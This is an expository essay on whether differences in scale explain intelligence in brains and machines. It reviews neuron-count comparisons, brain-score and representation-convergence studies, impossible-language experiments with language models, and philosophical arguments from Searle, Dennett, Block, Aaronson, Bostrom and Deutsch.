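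Schubert and colleagues tested in 2018 whether making people think faster also makes them more intelligent. They gave volunteers nicotine, which speeds up processing, and compared the results with those from a placebo. Nicotine made the volunteers' processing faster but did not improve their intelligence test scores. The most likely explanation for the strong correlation between speed and intelligence is that they share a cause, such as the quality of the brain's connections, which nicotine doesn't change. However, a brief boost can't show what a lifetime of faster processing would do. A child who thinks slightly faster for fifteen years might learn more and score higher as a result.

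### Why species and individuals can differ for different reasons

The weak correlations among people don't refute the theory that neuron counts explain the gap between species, because those counts vary much less among people than between species. Suppose that ability depended only on how many times the number of cortical neurons had doubled. Going from a rhesus monkey's 1.7 billion to a human's 16.3 billion takes about 3.3 doublings. A person with 10% more neurons than average has an advantage of about 0.14 of a doubling, roughly 1/24 of the gap between the species. Schooling, health, sleep and small differences in wiring could easily hide an effect that small, even if neuron count produced almost the whole difference between the species.

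A correlation between brain volume and test scores among people might also have nothing to do with why people differ from monkeys. Good childhood nutrition, for example, might raise both. Cantlon and Piantadosi say that their theory does not cover differences within a species.

Comparisons between species are also limited, because only one living species has language, mathematics and accumulated technology. People differ from chimpanzees in their number of neurons, but also in their long childhood, dexterous hands and habit of teaching. These traits all changed over the same few million years, so we can't isolate the effect of any one of them. Comparing species can show that more cortical neurons usually go with more flexible behavior, but not how much of the remaining gap between other animals and humans neurons alone would explain.

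## What can a machine's success tell us about how human minds work?

Nobody can enlarge a chimpanzee's cortex and leave the rest of the animal as it was, but developers do almost exactly that with neural networks. Machines therefore seem to offer a way around the limits of comparing species. If a network gained an ability by growing, perhaps our ancestors gained it in the same way. In steps, the argument is:

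1. Machines gained a certain ability mainly through scale.
2. People have the same ability.
3. So people have it mainly through scale.

The third step follows from the first two only with another premise, that similar performance has similar causes. Flight shows why that premise is unreliable. Birds and airliners both stay up by pushing air downward, but a bird flaps its wings and gets its energy from food, while an airliner has fixed wings and burns jet fuel. Studying an airliner's engines therefore wouldn't reveal how a pigeon powers its flight. Different mechanisms can produce the same ability, which philosophers call multiple realizability.

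Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, borrow another example from the cognitive scientists Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin. Two clocks look identical and keep the same time, but one is digital and the other analog, so you can't learn how the analog clock works by opening the digital one. Similarly, a machine that thinks as people do should behave as they do, but we can't infer from humanlike behavior that a machine thinks as people do.

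### Unnecessary, or absent?

A machine's success can support the conclusion that an ability doesn't require some special mechanism. It can also support the stronger conclusion that people don't have that mechanism, but it can't prove this. In the same way, an aircraft proves that flight doesn't require feathers, but not that birds have none.

Even the modest conclusion depends on two conditions. The first is that the machine really has the ability, which a high score may not show because a test can be easier than it looks. BLiMP, the grammar test used in the BabyLM contest, includes sentences meant to check whether a model can match a verb to a distant subject. Kodner and colleagues found that in two-thirds of these sentences, the subject was right next to the verb. In the rest, a model could get a perfect score by matching the verb to the first noun.

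The machine must also lack the mechanism in question. A network that starts without rules of grammar might build some during training, and its success would then show only that the rules needn't be innate.

Success also gives some support to the stronger conclusion, because it removes one reason for believing in a special mechanism, which is that nothing else could produce the ability. Suppose someone is 80% confident that people are born with a special mechanism for grammar. They think a general-purpose network has a 90% chance of learning grammar if people learn it by general means, and a 45% chance if people have the special mechanism. When the network succeeds, the odds in favor of the mechanism fall from 4:1 to 2:1, and their confidence falls to 67%. If they had thought success equally likely in both cases, their confidence would have stayed at 80%. To go much further, researchers need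 evidence about how the machine and the brain each work.

### Predicting brain activity

One way to get evidence about how human minds work is to compare brain activity directly with activity inside a language model. Volunteers read or listen to a text while a scanner or electrodes record their brains. Researchers run the same text through the model, record the numbers inside the network, and fit a formula that predicts the brain signal from those numbers. They then test the formula on text they didn't use to fit it. The better the predictions, the higher the model's "brain score".

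*Mapping Brains with Language Models* (2023) describes the best-known comparison, a 2021 study by Martin Schrimpf and colleagues that tested 43 models against three sets of brain recordings. Transformers predicted brain activity better than older kinds of network, and larger models did better than smaller ones. *Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?* (2025) compared 14 models with brain scans and found that those that understood sentences better also matched the scans more closely. If scale made both people and machines good at language, we should expect roughly these results.

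But much simpler features can also predict brain signals. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and Song (2024) found that on one set of recordings, the models' scores came largely from sentence length, position in the text, and a fixed list of numbers for each word that ignores its context. Sentence length and position fully accounted for the surprisingly high scores that untrained networks had achieved.

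*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Xiao Jia, 2026) used a stricter test, in which a model's predictions had to beat both a simple baseline and the best of several decoys, such as random numbers or the model's own activity shifted in time. The predictions beat the baseline in 196 of 414 comparisons, but did not beat both in any. The test did detect similarity between repeated recordings of brain activity in one data set, but not between different people listening to the same podcast, whose brains presumably process speech in much the same way. It may therefore also miss real similarities between brains and models. Jia does not present the result as a verdict on all language models.

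*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) reports contrary evidence. Researchers trained language models to predict brain activity badly while still predicting text well, and the models became worse at tasks involving grammar and meaning. This suggests that models need the information that predicts brain activity, though a model and a brain could still use that information differently.

### Do large models converge?

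*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) offers the best defense of the missing premise, that like performance has like causes. It argues that as networks grow and learn more tasks, they come to represent the world in the same way. An easy task has many solutions, but few solutions work for a thousand tasks at once. An aircraft matches a bird only at flying, but a machine that also had to perch on twigs and live on insects might have to be much more like a bird. By this reasoning, the premise becomes safer as the performance covers more tasks.

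One test for convergence compares which items each network treats as similar. Suppose we have 1,000 items, each a picture with a caption. A vision model turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a language model does the same for each caption. For each item, we find the ten nearest neighbors according to each model. If the two sets share three items, the score for that item is 0.3. Unrelated models would score about 0.01 on average.

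Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks also represented pictures more similarly. Language models that were better at predicting text had representations more like those of vision models, even though the two kinds were trained on different material. Huh and colleagues named the hypothesis after Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and text are the shadows, and the networks learn to represent the things that cast them.

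*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can look more alike just because they are larger. On some common measures, two unrelated networks get a similarity score that grows with d/n, where d is how many numbers represent each item and n is the number of items. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons and two 48-layer networks allow 2,304, so the deeper pair has more chances to get a high score by luck.

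To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that pictures no longer matched their captions, then measured how much similarity remained. After the correction, most of the convergence in the overall arrangement of items disappeared. The networks still placed the same items near each other, but the distances between those items did not match across networks.

Captions cause another problem, because two people will describe the same scene differently. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) reports that a language network with only 22 million parameters seemed to match vision models better than any of the 7-billion-parameter models tested. After a correction for differences between captions, the small network fell behind one family of larger models on one data set.

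Some convergence therefore seems real, but it is narrower than originally hypothesized. It might also come partly from human interests, since vision models learn from pictures that people chose to take and language models learn from what people chose to write. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that if brains are converging on the same representation, larger and better models should resemble brains more closely. Schrimpf's results fit that prediction, but the decoys in Jia's test make it hard to know how much evidence for convergence those results provide.

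### Shared mistakes

Shared mistakes can reveal more than shared successes, because there are many ways to get a question wrong. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people immediately say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. *Generality*, a chapter of Blaise Agüera y Arcas's *What Is Intelligence?* (Antikythera), describes similar tests on chatbots. They tended to take the same shortcuts as people when they had to answer immediately, but avoided many of the errors when they could reason step by step. Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, suggests that quick and careful thinking use a single mechanism, run once or many times, in both people and machines. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) also cites several studies that found human-like biases in chatbots.

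Language models have learned from a great deal of human writing, so they could have copied our mistakes along with our knowledge. The improvement from step-by-step reasoning is harder to explain as copying, but any system that is short of time may have to rely on shortcuts, whatever its mechanism.

Other mistakes differ between humans and machines. Children learning English, German or Spanish often apply a regular rule to an irregular verb, saying "feeled" instead of "felt". Kodner and colleagues put the rate at 5–10% of the relevant verbs. Children learning English apply an irregular pattern to a regular verb, such as "wang" for "winged", only about 0.2% of the time. As of 2023, after four decades of attempts, neural networks trained on verb forms had not reproduced this pattern, even when they were more accurate than earlier networks.

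### Could language models learn an impossible language?

The longest dispute over what machines can tell us about people concerns grammar. Noam Chomsky has argued since the 1950s that children hear too little language to work out its rules, so they must be born with a "universal grammar" that limits which rules they consider. Steven Piantadosi, who also helped develop the information-capacity theory of human intelligence, argued in 2023 that language models refute Chomsky's approach. The models learned grammar even though their design places few limits on what they can learn, and he expected models trained on small amounts of text to keep improving.

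Kodner and colleagues replied that no learner with realistic amounts of time and data can consider every possible rule. If a network learns from as few words as a child hears, its design must favor some rules over others, and those preferences might amount to a kind of universal grammar. The early BabyLM results support Piantadosi's expectation about small data, but they don't resolve this objection. Chesi (2025), in *A Conclusive Remark on Linguistic Theorizing and Language Modeling*, adds that universal grammar is a theory of the learner, so it should be compared with the network's architecture rather than with the trained model.

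Chomsky and two colleagues raised a different, testable objection. They wrote in The New York Times in March 2023 that language models learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". The linguist Andrea Moro made a similar claim. Their standard example of an impossible language has rules that depend on counting words. English adds an *s* to the verb in "he cleans", but as far as linguists know, no language puts such a marker four words after the verb. Grammatical rules apply to phrases of any length. If networks learn counting rules as easily as the rules of real languages, they must lack whatever stops people from using counting rules.

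In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) trained small GPT-2 networks from scratch on the BabyLM text and on altered versions of it. They shuffled the words of each sentence in some versions, reversed them in others, and moved the verb marker four places along in others. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

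The networks learned normal English more efficiently than the altered versions. The difference was large for the shuffled versions but small for the reversed ones and those with counting rules. In a closer test of the counting rules, the networks learned where to expect the marker, though not as well as when it came straight after the verb. Kallini and colleagues trace the preference for English to "information locality", the tendency of words that help predict one another to stand close together. Such a preference could help with many tasks besides language.

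Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, were not persuaded. Randomly shuffled sentences have no word order to learn, so any learner would find them hard. Another version used a different fixed shuffle for each sentence length, so the networks had to learn what amounted to many languages at once. They think the orderly but impossible languages are the informative ones, and networks learned several of those almost as easily as English.

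*Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025) repeated the experiment in nine languages, with six alterations to each. GPT-2 learned the real language more easily in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. Ordinary Russian and Italian were also harder for it to learn than any of the altered versions of the other seven languages. Ziv's team split text into tokens differently from Kallini's team and used a different training schedule, which might explain the disagreement. But they argue that if networks really shared a human preference, it shouldn't disappear with changes like these.

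All these experiments used a network with about a thousandth as many parameters as GPT-3, so they say little about scale. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, tested models of up to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage by which each alteration raised perplexity above that of a matching version of normal English:

| Alteration | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
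|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 33.6% | 39.3% |
| Fixed shuffle for each sentence length | 58.3% | 21.8% | 17.0% |
| Every second word first, then the rest | 30.3% | 13.3% | 10.1% |
| Verb marker four words late | 32.9% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| Part of the sentence reversed | 9.9% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The two Qwen models had trained on the same amount of text, so they give the fairest comparison. The larger one had a smaller gap for every alteration except the random shuffle, which has no pattern to find. However, both had already learned from trillions of tokens of ordinary text and may have processed the altered sentences as modified English, which a child raised on an impossible language could not do.

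If people do find these languages hard, scaling up makes networks less like people in this respect. That makes it harder to explain human language by the success of the largest models. Jia and colleagues conclude that large models learn language differently from people, relying more on meaning and less on grammatical structure.

The evidence about people is thin, though. In a 2003 study by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues, adults learned an artificial version of Italian with impossible rules about as quickly and accurately as real Italian, although their brains seem to have processed the two differently. According to *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025), the brain's language networks become less active when people process impossible structures. Adults learning a few rules are also a poor substitute for infants learning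 a whole language, and it would be unethical to raise a child with an impossible one.

Chomsky's claim of equal facility is therefore too strong for small networks and more accurate for large ones. Piantadosi's evidence supports the modest conclusion that a learner with enough text doesn't need a built-in grammar, but it doesn't show whether children have one.

### Is intelligence just prediction?

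Agüera y Arcas defines intelligence as prediction, whatever the predictor is made of, so his definition makes no distinction between machines and people. On his account, a bacterium predicts where food will be, a brain predicts what will follow from its owner's actions, and a language model predicts the next token. In an interview with MIT's Poggio Lab, he says he once expected intelligence to need some special ingredient, but changed his mind in 2021 after talking to LaMDA, an early Google chatbot. He says the transformer has "nothing magical about it" and that progress "really has been just a scale game".

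Even if this definition is right, it describes only what intelligence does. Guest and Martin's clocks both tell the time, which is what clocks are for, but that doesn't explain how each one works. Agüera y Arcas accepts that bacteria and brains use different mechanisms. He also says in the interview that making transformers bigger won't solve every problem. A model can hold all of *The Lord of the Rings* in its short-term memory, but this doesn't give it a long-term memory like ours, and it can do worse as the text builds up because it never forgets anything.

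His better evidence comes from the brain. In people who can read, a small region on the underside of the left side of the brain specializes in written words. Writing is only a few thousand years old, and until recently most people couldn't read, so this region can't have evolved for reading and must have become specialized through general learning. A specialized region for speech could in principle develop the same way, so finding one wouldn't prove that people are born with a language mechanism. The stronger conclusion needs evidence like this, although speech is far older than writing, so evolution has had much more time to adapt the brain to it.

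*Generality* also describes an experiment that counts against the scale view. In 2023, Microsoft researchers trained networks on simple stories written in the vocabulary of a three- or four-year-old, and networks with only ten million parameters could follow and reason about them. Agüera y Arcas very roughly compares a network of that size to a bee's brain. If results from machines applied directly to animals, a chimpanzee's brain would be far larger than simple stories require, so its size couldn't explain why chimpanzees don't tell them. The comparison is weak, because a parameter isn't a neuron and a much larger model had written the stories. But anyone who rejects it for those reasons should be just as careful about comparing brains with the largest models.

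### Imitation and explanation

Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues take the objection further in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They argue that building a machine that behaves like a person would not by itself explain how people think. They also offer a proof that learning to imitate human behavior from examples is intractable, meaning that the computation required becomes infeasible as situations grow more complex. If the proof holds, any machine that companies can build would be at best a "decoy", which seems human only until someone finds a situation where it behaves unlike a person.

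The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. Human behavior is highly structured, and a learner whose biases suit that structure may not face the hardest cases. The proof also concerns imitating people, so it doesn't limit how well machines can do mathematics or write programs by other methods. Their first point doesn't depend on the proof. Even a perfect imitation would leave us with two systems to explain, unless we had independent reasons to think they worked alike.

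A machine could help us understand human minds even if it works differently. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, imagine dolphin scientists who study how dolphins find prey by echolocation, then come across sharks, which can find prey by sensing electric fields. Studying the sharks would show the scientists which parts of the problem any hunter has to solve and which of their assumptions were true only of dolphins, though it wouldn't explain how dolphins hunt.

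Researchers can also rebuild a network and train it again, which they can't do with a child. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, propose to alter networks step by step until they separate possible from impossible languages as people do. They stress that each alteration needs an explicit hypothesis about what it corresponds to in the human mind. For example, a transformer has in effect a perfect memory for long stretches of text, and they suspect that weakening this memory would make the network favor human languages more strongly. Cantlon and Piantadosi think people gained their special abilities because their capacity grew. This experiment would test whether our preference for certain kinds of grammar comes from the limits that remain on that capacity.

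## Can a difference in amount become a difference in kind?

In physics, more of the same thing sometimes behaves in a new way. Philip Anderson's *More Is Different* (1972) gives the example of ammonia, whose molecule is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. Quantum mechanics lets the nitrogen slip through the triangle of hydrogens, turning the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape and twice the weight, and it flips a tenth as often. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody has seen it flip at a measurable rate, although in theory it should. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, twists one way and never reverses.

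All these molecules obey the same laws, but a chemist has to treat the direction of the twist as a fixed property of sugar, while ammonia doesn't keep the same direction for long. Anderson concluded that even if everything reduces to simple laws, we can't necessarily work out from those laws how large things behave. Physicists had all the laws needed to explain superconductivity, in which some very cold materials lose their electrical resistance, 30 years before anyone explained it.

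Anderson's molecules change by degrees, but some thresholds are sharp. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split others. In a small lump, most of the neutrons escape. If each split causes 0.9 further splits on average, one split leads to a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ..., or 10, and the reaction dies out. At 0.99 the total is 100. At 1.01 each generation is larger than the last, so a slightly larger lump of the same metal can explode. Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that minds might have a similar threshold. He thought that an idea put to most minds produces less than one further idea on average, but that a few minds will build a whole theory from it. He placed animals well below the threshold.

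These cases show that a difference in amount can become a difference in kind, but they don't show that this happens in minds. Anderson warned that there may be no useful parallel between simple physics and complicated biological or cultural cases. Anyone who proposes a threshold for intelligence has to explain what produces it, as Cantlon and Piantadosi do when they argue that an animal with room for three items in memory can never notice the four-item pattern ABAB.

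They also have to say what is new past the threshold. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, separates two questions that people often confuse. The practical question is whether anyone could write a program that passes Turing's test, and the metaphysical question is whether such a program would understand anything or be conscious. The two most famous thought experiments in this debate, about a man in a room and a giant table of conversations, concern understanding, while the arguments about fast minds and superintelligence mainly concern ability.

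### The Chinese Room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responded to programs from Yale that answered questions about short stories. Given a story about a man who stormed out of a restaurant without paying because his hamburger was burned, such a program could work out that he hadn't eaten it. Some researchers thought the program literally understood the story.

Searle imagined doing the program's job himself. He sits in a locked room and receives sheets of Chinese writing, which he can't read. To choose which symbols to hand back, he follows an English rule book that identifies symbols only by shape. If the rules are good enough, people outside can't tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the program does only what he does, so Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

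Ten years later, Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, stated the argument in three premises. The first is that programs are purely formal, which means they work with symbols without using their meanings. The second is that minds have contents, so thoughts are about things. The third is that formal symbols are not enough to produce contents. He concluded that a program is not enough to produce a mind. He accepted that machines can think, since he regarded people as biological machines, and he allowed that something made of other materials might think if it had causal powers equal to those of a brain.

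A common reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorize the rule book and do everything in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Others suggest a program that copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle responds by imagining the man opening and closing valves in a huge set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. He says that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese.

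These stories are easy to picture only because they leave out the amount of work. A man doing one operation a second by hand, without sleep, would need about 2,300 years to produce a single token from a model with 36 billion parameters. To do without the rule book, he would have to memorize 36 billion numbers. Nobody has a reliable sense of what such a system would or wouldn't understand. This makes the intuition about the room weaker evidence for Searle's conclusion, though it doesn't refute Searle, who thinks size and speed are irrelevant.

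### Light in a dark room

Churchland and Churchland (1990) made this objection in *Could a Machine Think?* with a story about light. In 1864 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The Churchlands imagine a critic who waves a magnet in a dark room. Maxwell's theory implies that the moving magnet produces electromagnetic waves, but the room stays dark, so the critic concludes that such waves can't be light. The critic is wrong because a hand moves the magnet about 10^15 times too slowly to produce visible waves.

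The story shows that a very slow version of a process can mislead us about what the process is, but not that speeding it up can create understanding where there was none. The Churchlands' Maxwell could truthfully say that the room is full of a kind of light that eyes can't detect. By the same reasoning, the Chinese Room might already contain a kind of understanding too slow for us to recognize. Yet the Churchlands agreed with Searle that the room doesn't understand. Their reason was that programs that manipulate symbols according to rules had performed badly at things brains do easily, such as recognizing objects. They had more hope for networks of simple units working in parallel.

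Searle rejects the comparison with light. Electromagnetic waves have physical effects, but symbols as such can only lead to the next step of the program. The man in the room could treat his symbols as chess moves, and someone at the window could read them as stock-market predictions, so nothing in the symbols makes them about hamburgers. A real computer does have physical effects, such as giving off heat, but the view he is attacking holds that the hardware makes no difference.

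That is a fair answer to the analogy, but the Churchlands also object that Searle's third premise already contains most of his conclusion. He replies that the premise is a logical truth. A logical truth wouldn't need the Chinese room to support it, so if Searle does need the room, he is relying on an intuition about a case far outside anyone's experience.

The dispute about size is clearest in Searle's version of the Chinese room for neural networks. He fills a gym with people who each do the work of one unit, and says that neither they nor the gym would understand Chinese. The Churchlands reply that no single neuron understands English either. They calculate that a fair model of the brain, with 10^11 neurons and over 1,000 connections each, would need at least 10^14 people, the population of more than 10,000 Earths. The Churchlands would expect such a system to think if someone could assemble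 it.

Searle grants that a system that large might have mental features that its parts lack, but says computation would not be the reason. One machine working step by step can carry out any computation that a parallel machine can. Searle argues that if the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese through computing, then the people in the gym don't either. In his view, no amount of computation can by itself produce mental features.

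### Does a mind have to be fast?

Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, agrees that the brain's causal powers matter, but he means the powers that guide a body through the world. He compares two machines that run the same program, one of them a million times slower and made of beer cans and string. If the fast machine sees a car coming and steps back after half a second, the slow one would take almost six days to do the same. Speed alone gives the fast machine an ability that the slow one lacks, and Dennett thinks we could reasonably call only the fast one a mind.

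He claims that speed matters relative to the surroundings, not that anything mysterious happens above a certain speed. If the rest of the world slowed down by the same factor, the slow machine would manage just as well. This argument works for crossing a road, which has to be done in time, but mathematics has no such deadline. The slow machine would eventually prove the same theorems as the fast one, and it seems odd to say that only one of them was thinking about them.

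Dennett also thought that probably only an organic brain could produce behavior as quick and clever as that of C-3PO, the talking robot in *Star Wars*. He cited an estimate that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, about 100,000 times as many as the parallel computers of the time. A single leading AI chip now performs roughly 10^15 operations a second. Matching the brain could still require a much higher rate if, as he suggested, molecules inside each neuron also do some of the computing.

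None of this persuades Searle, who told Dennett that "control powers by themselves are irrelevant". In Searle's view, a robot could behave exactly like a person and have no mind. Dennett concludes that Searle's real subject is consciousness, and objects that if the brain's special power has no effect on behavior, nobody could find out which other systems have it. In a later letter to *The New York Review of Books*, Dennett complained that Searle had never answered *Fast Thinking*.

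### A machine that looks up its answers

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) argues that perfect behavior isn't enough for intelligence, by which Block means having thought or reason at all. Two people can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Block imagines a huge team of programmers listing all those in which the second speaker's lines make sense, perhaps by deciding what his Aunt Bertha would say.

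The machine stores this list. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence. When the judge responds, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. The machine would talk sensibly for an hour whatever the judge said, but Block thinks it would have "the intelligence of a toaster".

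Chollet used a smaller table to make a similar point about skill. Block concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behavior. The system doesn't have to work as people do, since he would call Martians intelligent even if their psychology was very different from ours. He considers Block's table unintelligent because its processing is so elementary. A copy that came together by accident, without clever programmers, would be just as unintelligent.

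The table couldn't exist in our universe, as Block's own figures show. He supposes that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation has 100 sentences. The number of possible conversations is then

(10^15)^100 = 10^1,500

Block also describes a smaller machine that stores one reply to each thing the judge might say. Only the judge's 50 sentences then multiply the possibilities, so there are (10^15)^50, or 10^750, possible conversations. Aaronson cites a cosmological limit of about 10^122 bits on any observable process. If each reply takes 100 bits, storing replies to every possible series of eight remarks would take 10^120 × 100 bits, which reaches that limit. A ninth remark would take 10^15 times as much storage. Block chose 10^15 arbitrarily as the number of sentences available to the judge each time, but even with only 1,000, the table would reach the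 limit after 40 remarks.

Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. He is arguing against a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, and one imaginable exception is enough to refute a definition. That seems right, but it leaves open whether any machine that could exist would converse so well without being intelligent.

### Does efficiency show understanding?

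A table of every sum of two 20-digit numbers would have 10^40 entries. A child can do the same sums after learning 100 single-digit additions and a rule for carrying. Anything that gets the answers right from so little stored information must be using the structure of numbers.

Several critics have answered Searle in a similar way. Aaronson summarizes their argument as saying that we agree the room doesn't understand because we picture something as simple as a giant lookup table. A program small enough to exist could not work like that. To converse as well as a person, it would need to represent abstract concepts, learn and reason, as we would expect of a mind.

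The argument depends on the difference between ordinary growth and exponential growth. Suppose one method takes n^2 steps to solve a problem of size n and another takes 2^n. When n is 10, they take 100 and 1,024 steps, but when n is 100, they take 10,000 and about 10^30. A computer a million times faster lets the first method handle problems 1,000 times as large, but the second can only go from a size of 100 to about 120. Aaronson thinks this kind of gap is especially useful to philosophers. A twofold difference in speed may depend only on this year's technology, and the distinction between finite and infinite is too coarse because even Block's table is finite. The exponential gap is a difference in amount that no realistic improvement in hardware can close.

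Aaronson finds the argument about understanding extremely interesting but does not endorse it. He is reluctant to accept its implication that one program could be conscious and another with exactly the same behavior not, because only the first is efficient.

Block discusses a related proposal from Dennett that a system counts as intelligent if it responds sensibly without an exponential explosion in the resources it needs. Block answers that accepting this proposal already concedes his main point, because it makes intelligence depend partly on what happens inside the system. The proposal may also exclude people, since our brains might only postpone the explosion long enough to cope with ordinary life. He also imagines a computer that predicts everything you would say by tracking all the particles in your body. Block doubts that this computer would be thinking, even though a second hour of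 conversation would take it no more work than the first. He admits that he hasn't fully argued for this.

Efficiency is therefore better treated as evidence of how a system works than as a definition of understanding. A 36-billion-parameter language model takes up about 6 × 10^11 bits and can converse for far longer than eight remarks, so it can't be working as Block's table does. It must be using some of the structure of language and of what people talk about. That should matter to anyone who thinks the right inner organization is enough for understanding, but it wouldn't persuade Searle, because the rule book in his room could be efficient too.

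### A dog with a thousand years to think

Arguments about speed alone are mostly about ability. In a 1993 essay on superhuman machines, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed and to consider whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. A dog sped up a million times would live through those years in less than nine hours. If the dog has no chance of discovering algebra in any given year, more years won't help, just as more attempts don't help a model that has no chance of succeeding on any of them. Vinge used the example to distinguish a mind that is only faster than ours from one that is superior in some deeper way.

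In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished speed superintelligence from quality superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At a million times human speed, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in about one working day. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and also vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than other animals. Bostrom thought that either kind could eventually build the other, so a mind that was at first only faster than ours might later become smarter too.

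Aaronson gives an example of how much more a good idea can help than speed. Anyone who can count sees that 21 pigeons can't fit into 20 holes with no more than one in each. A program that tried all 20^21 arrangements, at a billion a second, would need about 66 billion years. Cleverer programs skip many of the arrangements, but researchers have proved that large classes of methods still take exponential time on problems like this.

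Speed helps a mind that already has suitable methods, as the measured gains from longer reasoning show. The pigeon example doesn't show that people have a kind of insight that machines lack. In 2011 Aaronson thought people were vastly better at noticing such patterns, but he added that anyone who relies on this advantage has to explain why no efficient program could ever notice them. That is much harder to explain after the mathematical results of 2026.

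### Are people universal explainers?

The physicist David Deutsch denies that a quality superintelligence, in Bostrom's sense, is possible. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he describes "jumps to universality", in which a small improvement removes a limit altogether. Roman numerals need new symbols for larger and larger numbers, but ten digits are enough to write any whole number if each digit's value depends on its position.

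Deutsch thinks human thought made a jump of this kind. He calls people "universal explainers", who can in principle understand anything that anyone can explain. If so, no machine could have an explanation that we could never understand. A machine that could also create explanations would be a person, and could differ from us only in speed and memory. We could make up for those differences with computers and written records.

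For Deutsch, people and such machines differ only in amount, while people and other animals differ in kind. An ape can copy a complicated series of actions, but he thinks it does so without explaining to itself what each step is for, so a faster ape would still not be a universal explainer. He applied the same reasoning to computers in a 2012 essay for *Aeon*, arguing that faster hardware would not produce a machine that thinks as people do until someone understood how creativity works. He pointed out that human DNA differs only slightly from chimpanzee DNA, so whatever makes people different must be fairly compact. His position is nearly the opposite of the strong form of the scale view.

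His position is still compatible with a threshold of the kind Cantlon and Piantadosi propose. A small increase in memory might have first let our ancestors hold an explanation in mind and improve it. A difference in amount would then have produced a difference in kind.

Deutsch's claim about explanation is harder to establish than the similar result in computing. Turing showed that a single machine can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory, so a person with enough time and paper could run the program of any superior machine by hand. But that person might not understand what the program had discovered, just as the man in Searle's Chinese Room doesn't learn Chinese by following the rules, as even many of Searle's critics agree. Deutsch's view also requires that people could come to understand the discovery by asking questions and improving their own explanations. According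 to Moshkovitz, nobody could read OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture without help from AI. People could read it with help, which fits Deutsch's view so far, but one case doesn't establish that this will always be possible.

Even if he is right, a difference in "only speed and memory" can be enormous. Aaronson asks what we should count as the power of the unaided human mind, and why we should allow it pencil and paper but not a computer. People can follow many arguments with a computer that they couldn't follow alone. A person might in principle be able to check by hand a calculation that takes a machine a minute, but finishing it would take thousands of years longer than a lifetime.

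## Does machine intelligence give people reason to be humbler about themselves?

Several writers have treated intelligent machines as the latest in a series of blows to human pride. Sigmund Freud described three earlier blows in a 1917 essay. Copernicus dealt the first by showing that the Earth is not the center of the universe, and Darwin dealt the second by showing that people descend from other animals. Freud thought psychoanalysis dealt the third by teaching that much of the mind works outside consciousness.

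Later writers added machines. In 1967 the historian Bruce Mazlish argued that people still believed in a sharp break between themselves and their machines, and would have to give up that belief too. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, in *The Fourth Revolution* (2014), named Alan Turing as the successor to Copernicus, Darwin and Freud, because computers had ended the human monopoly on processing information. Floridi did not think computers had to understand anything to do this.

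Cambria, Mao and colleagues (2026), who include the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, go further and call AI a fourth "decentering", in which people lose their supposed place as the most intelligent beings. They think neural networks threaten that place more than older programs did, because the older programs imitated logic and the networks also imitate intuition. For example, it is absurd to say that all dogs are male and all cats are female, or the reverse. Logic can't decide between the two, but to many people the first feels more plausible. Cambria and colleagues think this is because the pattern of brain activity that represents "dog" is more like the pattern for "man" than the pattern for "woman". Artificial networks also represent meanings as patterns that can be more or less alike.

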